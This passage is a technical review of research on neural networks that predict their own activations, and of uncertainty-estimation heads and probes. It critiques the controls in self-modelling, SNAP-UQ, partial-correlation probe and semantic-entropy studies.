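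Self-prediction can help with self-monitoring because a failed prediction can serve as a warning. If a network's activations are normally easy to predict and suddenly aren't, the input is probably unusual.

In self-modelling, a network can also reduce its prediction error by changing its own activations to make them easier to predict. This isn't possible when the network is learning to label photographs, because the correct labels are fixed.

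### The self-modelling experiments

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, suggested that a network would simplify itself for this reason. They gave classifiers extra outputs that predict $n$ hidden activations, and trained them from initialisation on

$$L = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{a}_i - a_i)^2$$

Here $L_c$ is the ordinary classification loss, $a_i$ is an activation and $\hat{a}_i$ is the network's prediction of it. The designer chooses the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$. The gradient flows through both $\hat{a}_i$ and $a_i$, so training can improve the prediction or change the activation.

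They tried this on three tasks, with ten training runs for each version of a network.

| Task | Network | Values of $w_s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | One hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18, a standard image network, with an added hidden layer of 2,000 units | 0.5, 1, 2 |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDB) | Word vectors followed by a hidden layer of 128 units | 100, 500 |

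For the digits and reviews, the network predicted the hidden layer just before the output. For the photographs, it predicted the added hidden layer and that layer's input.

The first measure of complexity was the width of the output-weight distribution, meaning the standard deviation of the weights in the final layer. When the distribution is narrow, many weights are near zero, and the inputs they multiply have almost no effect on a unit's output. The network may therefore be using only some of its parameters.

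The second measure was the local learning coefficient, also called the real log canonical threshold. It describes how much the weights can vary around a trained solution while the loss stays low. Take a model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, whose loss is $u^2 + v^2$. The settings with a loss below $\varepsilon$ fill a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so making the tolerance $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller makes the area a hundred times smaller. If the loss is only $u^2$, $v$ doesn't matter, and the low-loss settings form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The same change in tolerance now makes the area only ten times smaller. In general, the volume of low-loss settings shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. It is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. A lower coefficient means the solution depends on fewer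 effective parameters.

Premakumar and colleagues removed the extra outputs before taking either measurement, so that all the networks they compared had the same structure. On all three tasks, the self-modelling networks had narrower distributions of output weights and lower learning coefficients than ordinary ones. A larger $w_s$ also gave a lower coefficient, except in a few digit networks that failed to learn their task. The width usually fell as $w_s$ rose for digits and reviews, but not for photographs. Premakumar and colleagues plot these effects but don't give their sizes in numbers.

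Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, except on the review task, where it rose a little, especially with $w_s$ at 500. But accuracy collapsed in the digit networks with 64 or 128 hidden units when $w_s$ was 20 or 50, presumably because training favored self-prediction over the main task. Their learning coefficients were also anomalous, since the estimation method assumes that training has reached a solution.

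The learning coefficients are rough estimates even for the other networks. The researchers estimated them by taking noisy steps around the trained weights, and chose the step size by judging the resulting loss curves by eye. The acceptance rate, a common check on this kind of sampling, should have been close to 1 but was fairly low. They think the rate was low because the step size never decreased, but say it isn't clear that decreasing it would improve the estimates.

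### Could the network just be shrinking its activations?

A network can reduce its self-prediction loss without learning anything about itself. Suppose three hidden units have activations of 2, 1 and 2, and the network always predicts zero for each. The average squared error is 3. If training halves the activations, the error drops to 0.75, even though the predictions haven't changed. Activation regularisation penalises the size of activations directly, and self-modelling may just be an indirect way of doing the same thing.

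A single hidden unit shows how close the two can be. Let its activation be $a$ and let the network predict it as $wa$, where $w$ is a learned weight. The self-prediction loss and its gradient on the activation are

$$(wa - a)^2 = (w-1)^2a^2, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial a}(w-1)^2a^2 = 2(w-1)^2a$$

At the start of training, $w$ is usually near zero, so the gradient is about $2a$, the same as for a plain penalty of $a^2$. When $w$ reaches 0.5, this pull towards zero is a quarter as strong. At $w = 1$, the network copies the activation perfectly and the pull disappears. Copying was possible in the digit and review experiments because the output layer predicted the same layer it read.

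When a reader raised this objection, the researchers agreed that the two losses are similar. But they said that self-modelling is more complex, because the updates to the prediction weights depend on how the activations vary together, and that the prediction weights never settled into simple copying.

Neither point answers the objection. The first shows that the losses differ, but not that this difference makes the networks simpler. The second may even strengthen the objection, because the loss keeps pulling activations towards zero as long as the copying is imperfect.

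The effect of shrinking on the two measures is harder to predict. If the activations halve and the output weights double, the network gives exactly the same answers, so shrinking alone could widen the distribution of output weights, which is the opposite of what the experiments found. Because this rescaling changes the width without changing what the network does, width is a poor measure of simplicity. But the classification gradient on an output weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so smaller activations slow the growth of the output weights, and their distribution could end up narrower after a fixed amount of training.

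This kind of rescaling does not change the true learning coefficient, but it could affect a rough estimate of it. With smaller activations, the same step in an output weight changes the loss less, so the network can look simpler than it is.

The deciding control would be a third set of networks trained with a plain activation penalty and no self-prediction. The penalty should be just strong enough to make their activations as small as those of the self-modelling networks. If the third set had equally narrow weights and equally low learning coefficients, small activations would be enough to explain the simplification. The researchers said they planned to make this comparison, but the 2024 paper does not include it.

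A stop-gradient on the target activations would be a useful second control, since the network could then no longer lower its loss by shrinking them. The paper does not report how accurate the self-predictions were. The share of the variation in the activations that the networks predicted would also be useful, because a network that always predicts zero explains none of it, however small its activations become.

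### Networks that predict their own attention

Premakumar and colleagues also speculated that a self-modelling network would be easier for other networks to predict. Two of them tested a related idea in Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. According to attention schema theory, the brain uses a simplified model of its own attention to help control it. The researchers gave small image transformers a rough equivalent of this model, an extra module that predicts the network's own attention weights. In training, this prediction counted for 5% of the loss and image classification for 95%.

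They then recorded attention patterns from "sender" networks and scrambled half of them. A "receiver" network had to tell the real patterns from the scrambled ones. It had already learned to classify images, and only its final block could still change. Each figure below is an average of 27 measurements, and guessing would give 50%.

| | Receiver has an attention schema | Receiver has none |
|---|---|---|
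| Sender has an attention schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender has none | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema in the sender raised accuracy by 18 to 26 percentage points, and one in the receiver raised it by 2 to 10. Networks with a schema were no better at classifying images or at learning to classify new kinds of image. Farrell and colleagues take this to mean that the schema helps specifically with attention, and that the gain doesn't come from a more complex network.

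But the schema module also switched off some of the attention weights, and the recorded patterns included these zeros. Patterns from ordinary networks did not go through this step. Zeros in particular places may make a pattern easier to tell from a scrambled version, whether or not the network can predict its own attention. Testing a sender that switched off weights in the same way but had no prediction loss would separate the two explanations.

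In another experiment, pairs of networks took turns colouring an image. They earned a shared reward for newly coloured pixels and lost some of it when both chose the same pixel. The average reward was 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. The overlap fell from 57.8 pixels with no schemas to 54.5 with two. In mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels while its partner coloured few. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the partner had become easier to predict, but the two networks may simply have divided the work unevenly.

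These results fit the idea that self-modelling makes a network more regular. However, none of the experiments measured output-weight width or the learning coefficient, so they can't confirm that the networks became simpler.

No independent replication of the simplicity result seems to have appeared. The closest newer work, *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026), studies a different kind of self-model. Its system disables or replaces parts of a network and learns to predict how these changes will affect the network's function. In an artificial network with 24 components, raising the number of tests on pairs of components from 4 to 56 reduced the average error on untested changes from 0.0335 to 0.0148.

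Tomaszewski included a control that would also be useful in self-modelling research. He kept the measured effects but shuffled which change had produced which effect. The prediction error was 0.0740 with shuffled data and 0.0138 with correct data, so the self-model had learned something about this particular network. However, choosing changes with the self-model was not significantly better than using remembered test results directly.

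### Using surprise to estimate uncertainty

*SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) uses self-prediction to detect when a network is likely to be wrong. It runs on microcontrollers, the small chips in devices such as sensors. These chips often lack the memory for several copies of a network. SNAP-UQ attaches small heads to two or three layers, typically one in the middle of the network and one just before the output.

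Each head reads a compressed version of the activations in the previous layer, $a_{\ell-1}$. The next layer, $a_\ell$, has $d$ activations, and for each one, $a_i$, the head predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$. The network computes the real activations anyway, so the system can check the prediction during the same run. The surprise at one layer, $e_\ell$, and the overall score, $S$, are

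$$e_\ell = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{(a_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad S = \sum_\ell w_\ell\, e_\ell$$

The weights $w_\ell$ add up to 1 and set how much each layer counts. If a head predicts 2 for an activation that turns out to be 3, the squared error is 1. This error adds 4 to the layer's sum if the predicted variance is 0.25, but 0.25 if the predicted variance is 4. If the heads are accurate, the score should average about 1 on familiar inputs.

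Training the heads requires no right-or-wrong labels, because the real activations are the targets. However, the designer needs some labelled examples to fit an S-shaped curve that converts surprise into an estimated chance of error before the device goes into use. By default, this estimate also includes the classifier's output confidence.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested how well the final score distinguished right from wrong predictions on a mix of clean and corrupted inputs. Its AUROC was 0.90 for handwritten digits, compared with 0.75 for output confidence. The corresponding figures were 0.94 and 0.90 for spoken commands, and 0.87 and 0.84 for CIFAR-10 photographs. On a stream of gradually corrupted digits, SNAP-UQ typically detected a drop in accuracy after 24 frames, compared with 42 for output confidence.

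Surprise can be low even when a network is uncertain or wrong, so it is not a general measure of uncertainty. If the training data contained many ambiguous digits, the network may process another one predictably and still be unable to classify it reliably. A network that has learned a wrong rule can also apply it predictably. The method is most useful when corruption disrupts the normal relation between layers. For photographs of a completely different kind, measuring how far the activations lie from those of known classes worked slightly better than surprise, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.94.

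### Do the prediction heads need joint training?

By default, SNAP-UQ trains its heads together with the main network. The heads use the same Gaussian loss as a variance head, with activations as the targets.

The shrinking problem also occurs here in a different form. Halving every activation, predicted mean and standard deviation does not change the surprise score, because the squared errors and the variances shrink by the same factor. But the loss also includes half the logarithm of each variance, which falls by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for each activation. Joint training can therefore lower the loss by shrinking the activations. A minimum variance and a penalty on extreme variances limit this. The designers also give the head loss a small weight, between 0.001 and 0.01.

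They warn that on very small networks the head loss can change activations in ways that harm classification. One remedy is to detach the target with a stop-gradient, so that the heads learn to predict $a_\ell$ without changing it. However, their formula applies the stop-gradient only to the target. The prediction depends on $a_{\ell-1}$, so some gradient could still reach the earlier layers unless the software blocks that too.

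Lamaakal and colleagues report that post-hoc heads kept at least 95% of the monitoring gain from joint training. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting accuracy drops was 0.66 for the baseline and 0.70 for SNAP-UQ. Losing 5% of that gain would lower SNAP-UQ's score by 0.002, less than its standard error of 0.006 over ten training runs. Post-hoc training added 2.4% to the time for each pass through the data, compared with 8.3% for joint training.

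They also report that detaching the target halved the variation between random seeds but did not significantly change the average results. This suggests that the gradient into the main network mostly made training less consistent and did little to improve the warning signal.

The evidence for both comparisons is thin. Each has only one sentence in an appendix, and the table cited for the detached version has no row for it. Still, the results agree with Jordahn and colleagues' finding that post-hoc training of variance heads often matched or beat joint training. Post-hoc heads look like the sensible default for a designer who only wants a warning signal.

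The comparison is much weaker evidence about whether self-modelling simplifies a network, because Lamaakal and colleagues did not measure complexity, and such a small weight on the head loss may leave the main network almost unchanged. Self-prediction can simplify the network only if its gradient reaches the shared layers, since a frozen network can't become simpler.

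## Does a head know more than the output probabilities?

A head usually carries a little more information than the output probabilities, but much less than its raw score suggests. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how well probes correlated with the losses of 14 language models. Controlling for output confidence reduced the correlation by 60% on average. Other studies report large gains over output confidence, but with weaker controls.

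### Why a high score isn't enough

The last hidden state determines the logits, so a head that reads it has enough information to compute the output confidence. Suppose a head does only this and outputs the largest softmax probability. If output confidence has an AUROC of 0.80, so does the head. Someone who saw only the head's score might think it had found information about reliability that the output probabilities lack, when it had only reproduced a number that was already available.

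A probe on a middle layer may still be picking up an early form of the output confidence. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) applied the output layer of a small Llama model to hidden states from earlier layers while the model solved grade-school mathematics problems. For each layer, this gives the token the model would choose if it stopped there and a confidence score for that choice. The scores already tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones a few layers before the end, though the difference was clearest at the final layer.

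A head with a higher AUROC than output confidence must be doing more than copying that confidence, but the extra information can still come from the output distribution. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.5 in two cases. In the first, one other token has the remaining 0.5, and in the second, 50 tokens have 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.69 nats in the first case and 2.65 in the second. If the model's probabilities are accurate, its average loss in each case equals the entropy. A probe that could tell the two cases apart would predict loss better than the top probability does, even if it used only information in the full output distribution.

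### Partial correlation

Partial correlation measures how strongly two quantities are related after accounting for a third. For example, children with bigger feet read better because they are older, and the correlation mostly disappears among children of the same age.

Here the quantities are the probe's score $s$, the main network's loss $\ell$ and the output confidence $c$. If $\rho_{s\ell}$, $\rho_{sc}$ and $\rho_{\ell c}$ are the ordinary correlations between them, the partial correlation of score and loss is

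$$\rho_{s\ell\cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{s\ell} - \rho_{sc}\,\rho_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{\ell c}^2)}}$$

Suppose the probe's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the loss, and confidence has a correlation of −0.7 with both. The partial correlation between score and loss, controlling for confidence, is then 0.02, so almost all of the probe's apparent success came from confidence. If the score's correlation with confidence were only −0.4, the partial correlation would be 0.34. The raw correlation is 0.5 in both cases, so we can't tell the cases apart from it alone.

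Carmichael uses a version that works on ranks and allows several controls. It replaces every value with its rank, uses linear regression to predict the ranks of the scores from the ranks of the controls, and keeps the part that the regression fails to predict. After doing the same for the losses, it correlates the two leftovers:

$$\rho_{\text{partial}} = \mathrm{corr}(r_s, r_\ell), \qquad r_x = x - C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top x$$

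Here $x$ holds the ranks of the scores or losses, and $C$ has one column of ranks for each control plus a column of ones. With a single control, this formula gives the same result as applying the first formula to ranks.

### Carmichael's experiment

The study is an April 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher. It concerns the loss on individual tokens of Wikipedia text, a much narrower target than whether an answer is true.

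Carmichael first used linear regression to predict the loss on each token from the largest softmax probability and the activation norm, which is the length of the hidden-state vector. A token's label is 1 if its actual loss was higher than this prediction and 0 otherwise. For example, a token with a predicted loss of 1.0 and an actual loss of 2.5 has a label of 1. Carmichael then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden state at one layer of the frozen model. For each model, Carmichael picked the layer that worked best and averaged over seven probes with different random starts.

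He then computed the partial correlation between the probe's score and the loss, controlling for the top probability and the norm. A stricter version also controls for the prediction of a small network, with 64 hidden units, trained to predict the loss from the final layer's hidden state. Any remaining correlation reflects information about the loss that this network did not extract from the final layer.

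On the smallest GPT-2 model, the raw correlation was 0.514. It fell to 0.289 with the first two controls and to 0.140 with the third. Controlling for activation norm made no difference, so the first drop came entirely from controlling for confidence. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014 after the first two controls, so the procedure doesn't create the correlation by itself. Carmichael also tried a control that allows for a curved relationship between confidence and loss, which left a slightly higher correlation (0.319).

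Across 14 models from six families, the first controls removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average. The reduction ranged from 43.8% for the small GPT-2 to 75.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

These controls do not include entropy, so a probe can still get credit for telling apart the two distributions in the earlier example. Carmichael added entropy as a control for three models:

| Model | Raw correlation | After confidence and norm | After adding entropy |
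|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.514 | 0.289 | 0.211 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.650 | 0.240 | 0.103 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.175 | 0.107 | 0.035 |

For Qwen, the total loss is 84% instead of 63%, so the 60.3% average is probably an underestimate of how much of a probe's signal is already in the output.

The Qwen result also raises a doubt about the final-layer control. That control left a correlation of 0.137, whereas controlling for entropy left only 0.103. The final hidden state determines the entropy, so a predictor that used this state well should have removed at least as much of the correlation. Carmichael showed that making the predictor up to eight times wider didn't help, which rules out its size as the cause, but the predictor may still have needed more data or different training. He calls the part that remains after this control "output-independent", which seems too strong for Qwen.

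### Familiar and unfamiliar text

The partial correlation also depends on the text. Carmichael tested the Wikipedia-trained GPT-2 probe on other text without retraining it. With the first controls, the partial correlation was 0.539 on Python code but only 0.086 on OpenWebText.

OpenWebText is an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, which excluded Wikipedia. The pattern may arise because GPT-2's probabilities already reflect nearly all the information available to the network about its likely loss on familiar text, while a probe adds more on unfamiliar text. Ordinary training would push a network this way, because using any information that helps predict the next token lowers the loss. Carmichael instead suggests that the signal on code comes from code's regular structure, such as closing brackets. Or the probe may just transfer badly to OpenWebText. Training a new probe on each kind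 of text would help separate these explanations, but doing so has its own problem.

Probes that Carmichael trained on Wikipedia kept 45% to 75% of their signal on C4, a large collection of web pages. But when he trained new probes on C4, they scored close to zero on six of seven models. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the Wikipedia probe scored 0.191 on C4 and the probe trained on C4 scored −0.029. The signal was therefore present in C4, but training on C4 failed to find it. Carmichael blames noisier labels on C4, but can't predict which models will have the problem.

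### How ordinary training can remove the signal

More surprisingly, some models in the study have hardly any signal left after the controls. Carmichael examined Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same data with nearly the same recipe.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | After confidence and norm | After final-layer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
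| Pythia 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Pythia 1.4B, duplicates removed from data | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, and all the others scored above 0.20. Size doesn't explain the gap, since the 1B model scored above 0.20 while a smaller and a larger model scored about 0.10. Greater depth doesn't explain it either, since the models with 32 and 36 layers also scored above 0.20. Nonlinear probes did little better on the low-scoring models, and no layer in those models gave a high score.

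However, no other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 attention heads, so the comparison can't show whether the depth, the number of heads or the combination matters. Carmichael acknowledges this and proposes training new models that change either the depth or the number of heads, one at a time.

He also measured the 1B and 1.4B models at ten points during training. Both have hidden states with 2,048 entries. These are the partial correlations with the first controls at seven of those points:

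| Training step | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

Both models had the signal early on and lost most of it by step 16,000. The 1B model later regained it, but the 1.4B model ended training without it. Both became much better at predicting text over the same training, with final perplexities of 20.6 and 18.4. The training didn't include an uncertainty head, so next-token prediction alone can change how much of the signal is available to a head added later.

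Carmichael concludes that training "erased" the signal in the larger model, but the checkpoint scores seem less clear-cut. If training had stopped at step 64,000, both models would have met the 0.21 that he treats as healthy, with the 1.4B model scoring 0.214. At step 128,000, the 1B model scored 0.206, just below that level. Swings of 0.1 between neighbouring checkpoints are nearly as large as the final gap of 0.14.

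Carmichael measures how far a probe improves on the output probabilities. If those probabilities already captured all the network's information about its likely loss, a probe would have nothing to add. Losing the signal therefore isn't necessarily a defect, since a low score can mean either that the output is already good or that the network never had the information.

### Llama and Qwen

Models from different developers also differ sharply. The Qwen 2.5 model with about three billion parameters scored 0.263 after the first controls, while the Llama 3.2 model of similar size scored 0.091. The lowest of the seven Qwen probes (0.225) was far above the highest Llama probe (0.102). Qwen models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters all scored between 0.21 and 0.28, whereas Llama fell from 0.286 at one billion to about 0.09 at three and eight billion. The final-layer control reduced the three-billion-parameter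 scores to 0.144 for Qwen and 0.031 for Llama.

The preprint's title attributes this to architecture, but its results point at least as much to training. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and attention heads and the same hidden-state size, yet Mistral scored 0.313 and Llama 0.093. GPT-2 Medium scored 0.290, although it has 24 layers and 16 attention heads like the low-scoring Pythia models. Carmichael accepts that the training recipe changes which architectures lose the signal. The developers' recipes differ in many ways, so comparing Llama with Qwen can't identify the cause.

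Problems with the probes could also explain some of the low scores. On the smallest Qwen model, the score stayed near 0.15 until the probe had about 450 training tokens for each entry in the hidden state, then rose to 0.215 at 600. Carmichael argues that the Llama probes had enough data, with over a million tokens each. But the failures on C4 show that a probe can score near zero even when another linear probe detects a clear signal in the same model and text.

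### Does the probe catch one error in eight?

Carmichael's most practical claim is that about one in eight of all errors are caught by a probe but missed by output confidence. In the test, each method flags the 20% of cases it scores as most doubtful.

Even random marking scores well by this measure. If confidence catches a share $c$ of the errors and a random method marks a fraction $f$ of all cases, the random method's exclusive catch rate is

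$$f\,(1-c)$$

For next-token prediction, Carmichael counts a token as an error if its loss is above the median. On GPT-2, at a flag rate of 20%, 14.9% of these errors were caught by the probe but not by confidence. Random marking would have caught 13.0% that confidence missed, so the probe's gain over chance was 1.9 percentage points. The 13.0% figure implies that confidence catches 35% of the errors. At a flag rate of 10%, the probe caught 10.8% that confidence missed, against 8.1% for random marking, a gain of 2.7 points.

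The gain in other models can't be much larger. Half of all tokens count as errors by definition, so the 20% that confidence marks can contain at most 40% of the errors. Marking a random 20% of tokens would catch, on average, a fifth of the remaining errors, which is at least 12.0% of all errors. The share of all errors that the probe caught and confidence missed was 14.5% for Mistral 7B, 13.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 12.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 11.6% for Llama 3.2 3B, the last of which is below chance. A probe can fall below chance because it often marks the same tokens as confidence does, and those don't count.

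The "one in eight" figure comes from question answering. Carmichael applied the Wikipedia probes to three chat models and averaged the probe scores over each answer. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), MedQA (medical exams) and TruthfulQA. At a flag rate of 20%, the exclusive catch rate was between 10.9% and 13.4% in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. It was lower in the other two, which were Phi-3 Mini on SQuAD (6.6%) and on MedQA (4.1%).

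Carmichael did not calculate a random baseline for these tasks and says he is not claiming a margin over chance. The best result was 13.4%, for Qwen on MedQA, where the model got 40% of the questions wrong. Confidence would catch 20% of those errors if it were useless and half if it were perfect. Of all the errors, random marking would therefore catch between 10% and 16% that confidence missed. The probe's 13.4% falls inside that range, so it isn't evidence that the probe helped.

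Output confidence was also more precise than the probe at every flag rate tested, meaning that a larger share of the answers it flagged were wrong. Someone who can check only a fifth of the answers is better off using confidence. Exclusive catch rates don't show whether someone who can check more should add the probe's choices or flag more answers by confidence.

The probe performed close to chance on fluent falsehoods, which are wrong answers that the model gives confidently. Its AUROC on this part of TruthfulQA was 0.499 for Qwen, 0.568 for Mistral and 0.556 for Phi-3 Mini. A second signal would be most valuable for these errors. The probe learned to predict surprising tokens, and a popular misconception may contain none, which would explain the failure. A head trained on right and wrong answers might do better.

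### Studies that found larger gains

Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, trained probes on right-or-wrong labels and reported much larger improvements. Their paper, from May 2026, looks at how an answer forms from layer to layer. Each layer's feed-forward network adds a vector $m_\ell$ to the hidden state, and the probe reads simple measurements of the path that these additions trace. One of them compares the distance travelled so far in a straight line with the length of the path:

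$$\frac{\lVert m_1 + \dots + m_\ell \rVert}{\lVert m_1 \rVert + \dots + \lVert m_\ell \rVert}$$

The measurement is 1 if two additions of lengths 3 and 4 point the same way, 0.71 if they are at right angles and 0.14 if they point in opposite directions. The probe combines eleven such measurements from every layer with the top softmax probability.

Eusebi and colleagues tested nine models on five sets of four-option questions. They scored each method by sorting the answers from most to least confident, taking the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averaging these rates, so a lower score is better. For example, if one of four answers is wrong, the score is 6.25% when that answer is ranked last (the average of 0, 0, 0 and 1/4) and 52% when it is ranked first. The table gives a few of their results, including those of a larger probe that reads the full hidden states.

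| Model and questions | Top probability | Trajectory probe | Full hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, academic knowledge | 50.51 | 28.68 | 29.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a summary | 42.19 | 21.13 | 13.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, academic knowledge | 11.09 | 10.86 | 10.74 |
| DeepSeek 67B, academic knowledge | 11.63 | 11.83 | 11.51 |

The trajectory probe beat the top probability in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset. It still did better in 35 without the top probability as an input. The gains were largest where the top probability performed worst, and often small elsewhere.

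That pattern would also appear if the probe were correcting faults that are visible in the output. Suppose a model picks option A too often and with high confidence. The top probability alone can't reveal this mistake because it doesn't indicate which option it belongs to. A head given all four output probabilities could learn to give a lower confidence score when A has a high probability, without access to any hidden state. Eusebi and colleagues did not include such a head, so their results can't show how much of the gain requires internal information.

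The researchers did control for the top probability in another way, by sorting answers into bins by confidence and measuring the AUROC of both output confidence and the probe within each bin. Output confidence was close to chance in most bins, partly because its value barely varies within a narrow bin. But the probe did better in nearly all of them, which is good evidence that it uses information that the top probability doesn't contain. They also compared right and wrong answers with almost identical confidence, but used only pairs that the probe had already classified correctly. That comparison helps show where in the network the difference lies, but not how often the probe succeeds.

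The advantage may not hold on other tasks. In preliminary tests on datasets left out of training, the probe beat the top probability in only some cases.

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, measured how widely each attention head spreads its attention. If a head gives token $j$ the weight $a_j$, its spread is

$$H = -\ln \sum_j a_j^2$$

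A February 2026 preprint covering five Qwen and Llama models and three sets of questions measures how widely each attention head spreads its attention. The measure is entropy, which is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and $\ln 4$, or 1.39, when four tokens share it equally. The preprint averages each head's entropy over the tokens of the answer and fits a linear classifier to these averages.

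The classifier's AUROC was 0.07 to 0.21 higher than that of the strongest scores that need no training, a group that includes token probability and token entropy. It was only about 0.02 higher on average than that of other trained classifiers, which use hidden states or a different attention measure, so most of the gain seems to come from having labelled examples. A classifier trained on the output probabilities would have had the same benefit, but Ostmeier and colleagues didn't test one. They also compared the methods side by side without holding confidence fixed, as Ghasemabadi and Niu did with Gnosis.

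Probes trained on the hidden state don't always outperform measures based on output probabilities. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) trained probes to predict whether code written by a model would be correct. For DiffuCoder, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for token entropy. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the probability of the written code.

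### Difficulty and length

Even a head that clearly provides information beyond output confidence may only be detecting long solutions or hard questions. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists the form of the answer as another such cue. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states predicted correctness at most about three percentage points more accurately than features of the prompt did, and 2.5 points less accurately on questions about obscure subjects. These differences were within the noise.

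*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* goes furthest in separating these explanations, though it covers only one small model, which runs its layers four times for every token. On synthetic logic puzzles, a probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning to predict whether the eventual answer would be right. Among solutions that had not yet stated an answer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. But on 1,164 further puzzles, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe. Adding the hidden states to that combination raised the AUROC by about 0.05, which was not statistically significant.

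Difficulty can't fully explain the probe's results, because when the study compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe gave the right one a higher score 74% of the time. However, a separate language model, fine-tuned and given the same 48 tokens as text without access to hidden states, did about as well. On these puzzles, the probe seems to pick up information that the token probabilities miss, but much of that information is also in the text the model has already written.

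## How does a head compare with sampling several answers or asking the model?

A head takes far less compute than sampling several answers, and on familiar kinds of question it is usually better than either sampling or asking the model at ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct. This advantage in ranking can disappear on unfamiliar questions. Some errors recur every time a model answers the same question, and heads seem to detect these mainly on questions similar to those they were trained on.

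Sampling means generating several answers to the same question and measuring how much they disagree. Asking means prompting the model to judge or rate its own answer. Neither needs access to the activations, so both work on commercial models that return only text.

### Measuring disagreement between answers

Sampled answers often differ in wording but not in meaning, so semantic entropy groups them by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the usual procedure, in which a second model compares the answers and groups two together if each implies the other.

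Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital five times, with "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The groups contain three, one and one answers, so their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k = -(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 2 \times 0.2\log_2 0.2) \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

A bit is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss, and 1.37 bits equals 0.95 nats. The result would be 0 if all five answers meant the same thing and 2.32 bits if each meant something different. Without grouping by meaning, these five answers would also score 2.32 bits, because no two have the same wording.

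Entropy measured from a few samples is noisy. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time, five samples will all agree on it about a third of the time ($0.8^5 = 0.33$), and the measured entropy will be zero. With ten samples this happens 11% of the time. But more samples take more compute, and Kossen and colleagues put the usual amount at five to ten times that of a single answer.

### Predicting the disagreement from one hidden state

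A semantic entropy probe is a linear head that predicts the disagreement between sampled answers without drawing the samples. To train one, Kossen and colleagues had a language model write one answer to each question and stored a hidden state from that run. They then drew ten more answers to each question, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They chose the cut-off that made the entropies within each group as similar as possible. For entropies of 0, 0.7, 1.9 and 2.3 bits, the cut-off would fall between 0.7 and 1.9.

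Once trained, the probe needs only one hidden state, so it adds almost no computation. It can use the hidden state at the last token of the answer, or at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. Training the probe requires the sampled answers but no answer key.

Kossen and colleagues tested the probes on Llama, Mistral and Phi models with four sets of questions. On kinds of questions they had not been trained on, the probes detected wrong answers better than similar probes trained on right-or-wrong labels, but less well than the sampling methods, which need more computation. The researchers argue that hidden states should encode semantic entropy more directly than truth, because semantic entropy is a property of the model, while truth depends on facts outside it.

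### Newer comparisons

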